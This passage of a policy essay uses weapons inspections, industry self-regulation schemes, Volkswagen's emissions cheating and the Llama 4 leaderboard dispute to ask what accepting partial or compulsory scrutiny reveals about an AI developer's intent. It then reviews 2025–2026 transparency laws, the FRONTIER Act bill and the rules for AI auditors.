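- Learning what inspectors can see: Iraq knew which buildings inspectors entered and in which months they came, so it could plan around them. Honest states are curious about this too. In 1995 the IAEA let members of its board read the full results of its trials of environmental sampling, the method that had caught North Korea. Only the Iranian and Israeli representatives came to read them.
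- Avoiding the suspicion that refusal brings: once Pasechnik had talked, a Soviet refusal would have looked like a confession.
- Division within the government: Soviet leaders disagreed about the cover-up, and the officials who wanted to reassure the West were not always the ones who controlled the laboratories. An invitation to inspectors may therefore have been sincere on the part of some officials and a deception on the part of others.

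So far the model has given a state that refuses inspection a payoff of zero, which ignores the suspicion that refusal creates. Suppose instead a cheater that refuses loses 9, because its rivals impose sanctions or arm themselves. It will then accept even the inspection whose scope the inspectors choose, since an expected loss of 7.5 is better than a certain loss of 9. This makes acceptance less informative but exposure more likely, so observers should give more weight to what the inspectors find than to the state's decision to let them in.

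A divided government is harder to fit into the model, which treats the sender as a single actor that knows its own aims. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions on biological weapons, so they could have given inspectors honest but incomplete answers.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In the cases so far, states with something to hide benefited from partial inspection. By contrast, when Iraq no longer had the weapons that other governments suspected it of hiding, it could not convince them of this.

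By early 1994 inspectors had removed or destroyed nearly everything that remained of Iraq's nuclear programme. They left in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. In the first two months after their return, nuclear, chemical and biological inspectors carried out more than 350 inspections with prompt access and found no forbidden weapons, according to Sanctions and Security (2020). On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme but needed more time. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. Baute (2004) points out in *Timeline Iraq* that their own search afterwards found nothing to contradict ElBaradei. Baute led the nuclear inspections, so he had a stake in this verdict, but other accounts of the search agree with him.

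In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed equipment and documents to hide its programmes, including much of the evidence that could have cleared it. Afterwards it could not prove how much it had destroyed, and inspectors had to dig remains out of the desert to make an inventory. The first of Kelley's (2023) six lessons for future disarmament is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly. According to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, no key nuclear disarmament issues remained by December 1998, but missing documents still left some uncertainty about Iraq's past work.

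Iraq also did little to resolve the remaining doubts. The Iraq Inquiry records that Iraq's new declaration told the IAEA nothing new on questions open since 1998, and that the agency had difficulty arranging private interviews with Iraqi scientists. Both could have been signs of a hidden programme, but Iraq had no revived nuclear programme to declare, and interviews are a poor test of honesty if scientists fear reprisals against their families.

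Iraq had audiences besides the Security Council. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his refusal to let inspectors back in. Yoder notes that a state may try to reassure a rival on one issue while trying to look tough on another. Iraq's position was harder because both of its audiences would see the same inspection results. If an honest state loses 7 in deterrence by being publicly cleared, its gain of 6 from accepting inspection becomes a loss of 1. It may then prefer to leave others uncertain about its weapons, which will make its behaviour look like a cheater's.

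This explains Iraq's earlier refusal better than its conduct after November 2002, when it gave inspectors the access they asked for. By then suspicion was probably the larger problem. If a government saw only a 10% chance that Iraq had disarmed, and inspections had an 80% chance of finding any hidden weapons, a clean result would raise its estimate only to 36%.

Some of that suspicion rested on bad information, such as the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. When the IAEA finally obtained the documents behind this claim, Baute needed only a couple of hours to see that something was wrong with them, and they are now widely regarded as forgeries. He was dismayed that several governments had handled them before they reached him. Better access to Iraqi sites could not have corrected a mistake like this, which the governments had made themselves.

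### South Africa's records

South Africa secretly built nuclear bombs, then dismantled them, melted down their uranium and joined the treaty in 1991. The other members then wanted the IAEA to verify that the country's declaration was complete, which meant finding out how much highly enriched uranium it had ever produced.

By chance, the enrichment plant had kept detailed operating records for 15 years, longer than its own rules required. Rich Hooper, an IAEA statistician, worked through them with a hand calculator to reconstruct what the plant could have produced. He gave his estimate before learning the declared amount, so that figure could not influence him. Forensic laboratories in several countries dated the ink and paper and found that the records were as old as they appeared to be. The plant's scientists explained a chemical problem that had reduced its output, which the inspectors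 could not have understood from the records alone.

South Africa also promised in writing that inspectors could go anywhere, at any time, and talk to anyone. Perricos and a colleague spent about four days in a vault matching records of each bomb to the numbered parts the South Africans had kept. The records could have helped someone build a new bomb, so the inspectors afterwards took them into the desert and burned them.

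Even South Africa was not fully open at first. It declared its highly enriched uranium in 1991 but did not reveal until March 1993 that it had made bombs. Perricos said that the inspectors would otherwise have had to raise the matter themselves, because the country had far more of this uranium than it could have needed for its research reactor.

South Africa's openness is good evidence that it had given up its weapons. A state still hiding a bomb would have been reckless to hand over 15 years of production records, since an inspector could have worked out from them that some uranium was missing. But by then South Africa no longer had a programme to protect, so its case does not show whether a government would disclose as much while its programme was still running.

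### How inspectors changed the rules

The IAEA began to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It planned most of its reforms in Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and ended in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards.

The reforms addressed the main weaknesses that Iraq and North Korea had revealed:

- Undeclared sites: countries that accept the protocol have to tell the IAEA about more of their nuclear activities, and inspectors can visit more places, including every building at a site like Tuwaitha.
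- Environmental sampling: after trials in about a dozen countries, the IAEA decided in June 1995 to take samples wherever its inspectors already had access. Hooper, who managed the programme, considers this the most important technical measure ever introduced into safeguards.
- Short-notice visits: under the protocol, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building at a site where they are already working. In Iraq they had kept a permanent team in Baghdad from August 1994 and arrived without any notice.

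Access and notice can both affect q, the probability of exposure. Suppose that access to undeclared sites raises the chance that an inspection covers a hidden activity from 5% to 30%. With a 90% chance of detecting an activity it covers, q is 27%, and a cheater that accepts inspection can expect to lose 2.1. But if long notice gives the cheater time to clean up and detection falls to 50%, q is only 15% and the cheater can expect to gain 1.5. Wider access may therefore fail to deter cheating unless inspectors can also arrive quickly.

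The IAEA's board also dropped its long-standing opposition to using intelligence that not every country could supply. In early 1993 it looked at satellite images of North Korea, and from then on inspectors could use such material routinely. This mattered because inspectors cannot ask for access to a site they do not know about. Informants had led them to documents in Iraq and to laboratories in the Soviet Union. The whistleblower rewards that Brundage proposes could give AI inspectors similar leads.

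Baute argues that inspectors with the protocol's powers would have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible for Tuwaitha but less certain for the rest of the programme. Foreign governments could have traced Iraq's attempts to buy parts for centrifuges, another kind of enrichment machine. But the equipment at Tarmiya was almost entirely home-made, and hardly anyone outside a small group of Iraqis seems to have known about it.

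The protocol gives inspectors much weaker powers than they had in Iraq after the war. Baute objects when newspapers say it allows access "anytime, anywhere", because only a defeated country is likely to accept such terms. Countries that had approved of tough inspections for Iraq and North Korea were less keen on them at home. Kelley warns that inspectors who give up a right struggle to get it back, so they have a reason to negotiate a broad scope at the start even if they don't expect to use all of it.

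### What accepting partial inspection can prove

Partial inspection can prove that a state's account of certain buildings or materials is accurate or, as in North Korea, false. But when a state chooses the scope of an inspection, its agreement shows only that it expects inspectors to find nothing incriminating within that scope. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that the state is honest and knows that it would have agreed whether or not it was. If the inspection had a 4.5% chance of exposing a dishonest state, a clean result raises the observer's confidence only to 71%.

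Partial inspection may be more useful as the start of an investigation than as evidence of intent. North Korea's agreement to admit inspectors revealed little about its intentions, but the samples they took gave them specific questions and a reason to request access to two more sites. Once North Korea could no longer choose the scope of inspection, its response revealed much more.

An honest state might refuse to open a military site in order to protect its secrets. But the IAEA offered to discuss arrangements that would protect North Korea's secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples. North Korea refused, although an honest state would have had much less reason to refuse on those terms.

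## Partial scrutiny accepted by companies

Companies also accept partial scrutiny, often by joining voluntary schemes whose members promise good conduct. Schemes to reduce pollution are useful for checking whether members behave better than non-members, because many American factories must report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to one.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

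A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. They agreed to ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and each company assessed its own progress every year.

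King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the rules set no emissions targets. Using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules.

King and Lenox studied emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

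Companies with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, though this finding is less certain. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

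Dirtier companies might have improved slowly even outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* accounts for this by predicting each company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. Pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, for example, might make Dow keener to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. In an early draft, some calculations showed that membership raised pollution by 7–9%, and the final version estimated an increase of about 16%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

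### Why the dirtiest companies join

Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the people its maker least wants, as when health insurance appeals most to those who expect to be ill. Responsible Care also offered a kind of insurance, because after an accident or a lawsuit a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Companies with dirty plants were more likely to need that argument. Membership also made companies look alike. Without it, each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences.

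Membership in a scheme can be a bad sign if dirty companies are more likely to join than clean ones. Suppose 70 of 100 companies are clean, and 10% of the clean ones and 20% of the dirty ones join. A member then has a 54% chance of being clean, compared with 70% for a company picked at random from the 100.

Companies with high emissions scores can have honest reasons to join a scheme, since they have the most to learn from its workshops. A high score is not evidence that a company wants to harm anyone. But a company that joins to seem cleaner than it is does not describe its safeguards truthfully, so it fails that part of the test for benign intent.

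### Adding outside certification

The industry eventually accepted much of the criticism. When the Duke Chronicle reported the findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the trade association said it had already replaced its old codes with a modern management system. Outside certification became mandatory in 2005.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after that change and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. King is more hopeful in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry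 Self-Regulation?*, where he cites later research suggesting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

The disappointing results may be due to what the audits covered. According to a 2013 draft of the certification study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, auditors had to confirm that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but not that its emissions were below any particular level. A heavily polluting plant can have such a system and pass. As with the weapons inspections, more careful auditing doesn't help much if the audit doesn't cover what matters.

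Independent verification seems to have worked better elsewhere. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, at thousands of American factories. The standard attracted companies that already had better records, and they improved further after adopting it. The chemical industry modelled its audits on ISO 14001, so the audits probably don't account for the difference. One possible explanation is that companies sought ISO certification for its own sake, while a chemical company that refused an audit would have had to leave its trade association. The association also lobbied for its members, so even a company with a poor record had good reason to stay.

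*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 schemes and found that members improved more when a scheme had more rigorous internal rules. Responsible Care fits this pattern well in its first decade but less well later, when its rules became stricter without a detectable effect on emissions.

An observer trying to judge a company, though, also has to consider which companies join a scheme, not just how it affects them. Membership can be informative even if the scheme changes nobody's behaviour, as long as mostly clean companies join. It can also be misleading when the scheme does improve its members, if they were much dirtier to begin with.

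### Volkswagen's emissions tests

The law required Volkswagen's cars to take an emissions test, so only the result could reveal anything about the company's intentions. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The cars contained software that recognised the test and ran the emission controls fully only while it lasted.

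The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, uncovered the problem by accident. It expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013 it had researchers at West Virginia University test two Volkswagens and a BMW on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within it.

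Steep hills and hard acceleration can raise the emissions of even an honestly designed car, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. The BMW's results made this innocent explanation less plausible but did not rule it out. After Volkswagen updated the cars' software, California's regulators tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. The regulators and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained the high emissions.

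According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, an employee told Californian regulators in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions, that the company's cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception that September and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software responsible.

Brundage mentions the scandal as a sign of how hard it can be to verify claims even about a technology as narrow as cars. But the university researchers could get ordinary cars and choose their own roads without asking Volkswagen, whereas nobody can test an unreleased AI model unless its developer agrees.

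### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

AI developers have also shown the public one version of a model and released another. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it a few days later.

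In Meta's defence, developers routinely test variants of a model, and a note in the announcement mentioned that the tested version was optimised for conversation. A less charitable explanation is that Meta expected most readers to miss the note and credit the released model with the score. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred.

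Later evidence favours the less charitable explanation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He did not run that team, so his account isn't conclusive, but he was well placed to hear what had happened.

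All this is evidence about whether Meta described its product truthfully, but it is almost no help in judging whether Meta planned to harm anyone. Meta denied a second accusation, that it had trained the models on test questions, and this remains unproven.

A similar gap at OpenAI looks more innocent. In December 2024 the company previewed its o3 model with scores of 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model it released in April 2025 scored 41% and 53%, at different settings. OpenAI may have benefited from the publicity for scores that no customer could reproduce. But the preview used so much computing on each puzzle that it would have been impractical to sell, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported the heavy computing use at the time. OpenAI also confirmed to the foundation that the released model was different, which it would have had little reason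 to do if it were trying to pass off one model as the other.

### Models left out of published results

A company can also limit what the public learns by excluding certain models from an assessor's report. OpenAI, for example, bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models.

OpenAI has an obvious innocent reason for this. Results on an unreleased model could show competitors what it is working on, and the model may change before customers see it. The terms alone don't show whether this is the real reason or whether OpenAI wants to hide a troubling model.

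Once OpenAI releases a model, competitors can examine it themselves, so there is much less reason to keep old findings about it secret. If OpenAI still blocked their publication, the innocent explanation would be weaker. Transluce can also say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If it said they had, readers would know that the published results were incomplete, though not whether the missing part was worse.

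*Frontier AI Auditing* observes that public information about outside assessments rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings.

### What makes partial scrutiny harder to exploit

Assessors can do more if they, rather than the company, choose which models to examine. But they need a complete list of models, and a dishonest company may leave off the most incriminating one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors also set their own criteria and change the scope as problems emerge, so that a company can't confine them to tests it already expects to pass. The experiment with Gujarat's factories suggests that it also matters who pays the auditors.

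Assessors can also publish a list of the requests a company refused, as Transluce plans to do. A single refusal is hard to interpret, because even an honest company has secrets to protect. Lists covering several companies would be more useful. If three developers let assessors read a certain kind of record and a fourth refused, the fourth would find it harder to claim that such records can't be shared safely. But assessors can't request a record or a model that they don't know exists.

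Employees often know when their company is cheating. Brundage proposes rewards for whistleblowers that would be available worldwide. He compares them to those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases of financial wrongdoing. Ideally the system would rarely pay out, because companies would expect to get caught and wouldn't try to cheat.

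Suppose 50 employees know about a deception and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If better protection raises each employee's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 92%. In practice the chances are not independent, since firing one employee can frighten everyone else. The Volkswagen employee spoke up only after years of deception, when regulators were already asking the right questions.

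AI companies have sometimes attached financial penalties to speaking up. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from most of these agreements. The terms may have been innocent, since companies often copy harsh terms into exit contracts without much thought, but they would still have discouraged warnings about real dangers. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 also shows that outsiders may be unable to check an employer's claim that it fired someone for mishandling secrets.

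Brundage warns that a badly designed reward system might also encourage people to leak valuable secrets, spread false accusations, or create the wrongdoing they then report. A confidential channel to a body that can investigate would reduce the first two risks, because whistleblowers could raise their concerns without publishing anything.

A company that fears whistleblowers may tell fewer people about its plans. If only five employees know, and each has a 5% chance of reporting the plans, the chance that anyone does is about 23%. Keeping the group that small is difficult for a project that needs many engineers and a large share of the company's computing power, but much easier for a few executives who plan to misuse a finished model.

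## When transparency is required by law

A law can require a company to accept scrutiny and limit its control over the terms. Accepting scrutiny is then not evidence of a developer's intent, because developers must accept it whether their intentions are good or bad. But the law also lets inspectors examine developers that would have refused.

### What changes when everyone must accept

In the earlier example, 70 developers are benign and 30 are ill-intentioned. If scrutiny is voluntary and 90% of the benign developers and 10% of the others accept it, an observer becomes 95% confident that a developer that accepts is benign. If the law makes all 100 accept, the observer's confidence stays at 70% until the results arrive.

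| | Voluntary | Compulsory, q = 0.3 | Compulsory, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers inspected | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Ill-intentioned developers exposed | 3 at most | 9 | 27 |
| Benign developers under suspicion for refusing | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief that a developer is benign | 0.95 after acceptance alone | 0.77 after a clean result | 0.96 after a clean result |

The prospect of exposure keeps most ill-intentioned developers out of a voluntary scheme, but a mandate includes them, so inspectors have to catch them. If the inspections are weak, 21 ill-intentioned developers pass, and the observer can be less confident that a developer that passes is benign than one that volunteered. If the inspections are thorough, the observer is about as confident as under the voluntary scheme and also learns the names of 27 ill-intentioned developers that would otherwise have been mixed in with the benign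 ones that refused.

Developers can still break the law by refusing inspection. In the running example, trust is worth 10, the common cost is 4 and exposure costs an ill-intentioned developer 30. If q is 0.9, that developer expects to lose 21 by submitting, so it would rather pay any fine below 21. A benign developer with valuable secrets might face a common cost of 12. It would lose 2 by submitting, so it would refuse a voluntary inspection but submit if the fine for refusing were above 2. With a fine of 5, this benign developer would therefore submit and the ill-intentioned one would still refuse, which would make refusal strong evidence of bad intent.

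Open refusal to comply with a disclosure law is probably rare. An ill-intentioned developer is more likely to hand over incomplete records, so the penalty for false or missing information may matter more than the penalty for refusing.

### What the rules demand in late 2026

The rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

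California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example would therefore fall under the European rules for systemic risk but not under California's law. Developers above California's threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the framework must describe, among other things, how they use national and international standards. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban is directly relevant to truthfulness, which is part of benign intent.

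New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. A bill in the New York State Senate would amend it to add outside verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York statutes as closely related.

The table compares these rules with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

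| Rule | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including training compute; a summary of training data; serious incidents involving systemic-risk models | The Commission's AI Office; the data summary is public | The Commission, with outside experts if it chooses | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
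| California, SB 53 | A safety framework; a report on each new model; critical incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | The public; incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | The public; a state office receives the incident reports | That office and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
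| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A safety framework; model reports; incidents; a redacted audit report | The public; the Commerce Department; the US and participating state attorneys general | A yearly auditor; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

For a company with €20 billion in sales, the fine can reach €600 million in Europe but would be at most a few million dollars for a single violation in California or New York. Besides the fine, a developer whose disclosure exposes wrongdoing may lose customers or face a suit under older laws, as OpenAI did in California.

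Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, though a company that broke it might lose the government's goodwill.

### Rules for the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on examining AI. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. A March 2026 version of the bill also banned conflicts of interest and provided for reporting auditors' misconduct, according to AGORA's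 *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the SB 813 framework "voluntary" and "flexible". Hiring a designated verifier can therefore still signal benign intent, and it is a better signal than before if the state keeps lenient verifiers off its list.

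Under an early version of SB 813, if someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption. It might have led the developers most worried about lawsuits to seek certification, much as Responsible Care attracted companies with dirty plants.

### The FRONTIER Act

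Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill in July 2026 after drafting it with Trahan, a Democrat. It sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ operations by size:

- All of them would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
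- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The verifier would also have much wider access than OpenAI's embedded assessors. This access and the threat of suspension would make it riskier for a developer to keep a dangerous secret. But the verifier's task would be to judge whether the developer reduces catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. It would not be looking for a plan to use an obedient model against other people, though it might find one in the records.

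The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also tries to stop auditors from being lenient. Under the bill, a developer could pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles the bonus for accurate readings in the Gujarat experiment, but it punishes mistakes instead of rewarding accuracy. The penalty may work less well with AI, because an auditor's mistake might stay hidden until a rare disaster.

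The bill has not reached a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The original would stop states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risks. The new version would override only less strict state laws, and would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

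### What can still signal intent

A developer can do more than the law requires. For example, no rule in the table requires anything like the access and publication rights that Anthropic gave METR. A legal minimum makes such extras easier to notice, because readers can compare what each developer adds to the same required documents. But an addition is evidence about intent only if it raises the chance of exposure. A longer framework isn't enough, since any developer can publish one.

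Opening records before the law requires it is also some evidence that a developer has nothing it needs to finish or hide before the deadline. Suppose a law will open a developer's records in a year. Early inspection could ruin a harmful plan that needs six months, or one that needs the year to move the evidence elsewhere. If the plan will take three years, inspectors will see evidence of it anyway, and letting them in now only brings the date forward.

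Support for a law is harder to interpret. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Even an ill-intentioned developer could benefit from endorsing such a law. In the running example, it would lose 21 from a thorough inspection. If its endorsement raises the chance that the law passes by only one percentage point, its expected loss is 0.21, which even slightly better publicity would outweigh.

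Developers also have business reasons to support regulation. A law binds their competitors too, and a federal law might spare them from complying with several state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, but the company was already publishing a safety framework, so it had to change less to comply than rivals that had none. Saxena quotes Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, as saying that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already have support from both the large developers and safety advocates. If nearly all developers support such rules, their support does little to distinguish one developer from another.

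### Who signed the European code

Companies' responses to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can help test how much a company's attitude to regulation reveals about its intent. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

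Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter was an overreach. Google signed despite similar worries, including that some requirements might expose trade secrets. The chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, joined other business leaders in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years. Mistral signed the code a week later.

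These choices are poor evidence of intent. The Act also binds companies that refuse the code, so Meta still has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Signing, meanwhile, offers benefits that even an ill-intentioned developer would want. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said that in the first year it would treat those that fell short as acting in good faith. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to accept a signature on the code as compliance with California's rules as well.

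xAI's partial signature even runs against what a developer with a dangerous secret project would probably choose. The safety chapter, which xAI accepted, is the one that calls for risk assessments and outside evaluation. A developer hiding such a project would have more reason to accept the copyright chapter and refuse this one. xAI's low score for transparency fits its refusal of the transparency chapter, but that could reflect a general dislike of disclosure as easily as something to hide.

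### Restaurant hygiene cards

Evidence from other industries suggests that compulsory disclosure can change how companies behave. In January 1998, after a television report showed filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants cards showing a letter grade for hygiene. Many cities in the county required restaurants to display the card in the window. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants, but few customers had seen the results.

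Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the cards in 2003. They found that hygiene scores rose and customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and they estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

The health result has not held up. When Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in 2019, they found the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards were introduced, so illness there would have fallen afterwards anyway.

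The higher scores are also ambiguous. Restaurants may have cleaned their kitchens, or inspectors may have become reluctant to put a B in a restaurant's window over a point or two. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored 90 or just above.

AI disclosure would probably affect customers less than restaurant hygiene grades do. Anyone can understand an A or a C, but someone who reads two safety frameworks may struggle to tell which developer is more careful. Restaurant inspectors also see the kitchen, whereas SB 53 mostly relies on what developers write about themselves.

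### How a weak rule can backfire

Weak rules can make products less safe than no rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on a product one after the other. The first creates a general-purpose model and chooses how safe to make it. The second, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety.

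Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. (In the paper, the companies bargain over the split.) Without regulation each adds 1 unit, so the product's safety is 2 and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

| Minimum safety required | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
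| 1.8 from the specialist | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 from the creator and 2.5 from the specialist | 2.5 | 3.56 | 3.31 |

In the second row, the required level is below what the companies were already achieving, yet safety falls. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless, so it leaves the specialist to make the whole investment. In the last row the creator can't do this, and both companies earn more than they would without regulation because the law guarantees that each will invest more, as the other wanted.

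Laufer and colleagues model safety standards, not disclosure, so their result applies only indirectly to the laws in this section. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act place their main duties on the creators of large models, which avoids the mistake in the second row. But a weak audit rule could have a similar effect. A developer that would have invited a demanding evaluator to win customers' trust might settle for the legal minimum once customers regard that as enough.

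### The case for making scrutiny compulsory

Voluntary disclosure has not unravelled as the theory predicts, so a developer's silence about compute still reveals little. A law that made nearly all benign developers publish would make silence more informative. Bommasani and colleagues argue for required publication, with independent checks on what companies publish. They also recommend legal protection so that outside evaluators can examine a model without fearing a lawsuit from its developer.

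A law also protects developers from losing by publishing first. Suppose a developer that publishes its internal practices gains 3 in trust but loses 4 to its competitor, which gains that 4 in know-how. A developer that publishes alone ends up 1 worse off. If both publish, each also gains 4 from the other and ends up 3 better off. Neither will start voluntarily, because each does best by staying silent while the other publishes. A law that binds both solves this, though a foreign competitor outside its jurisdiction could still use the know-how without publishing its own.

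### Objections and replies

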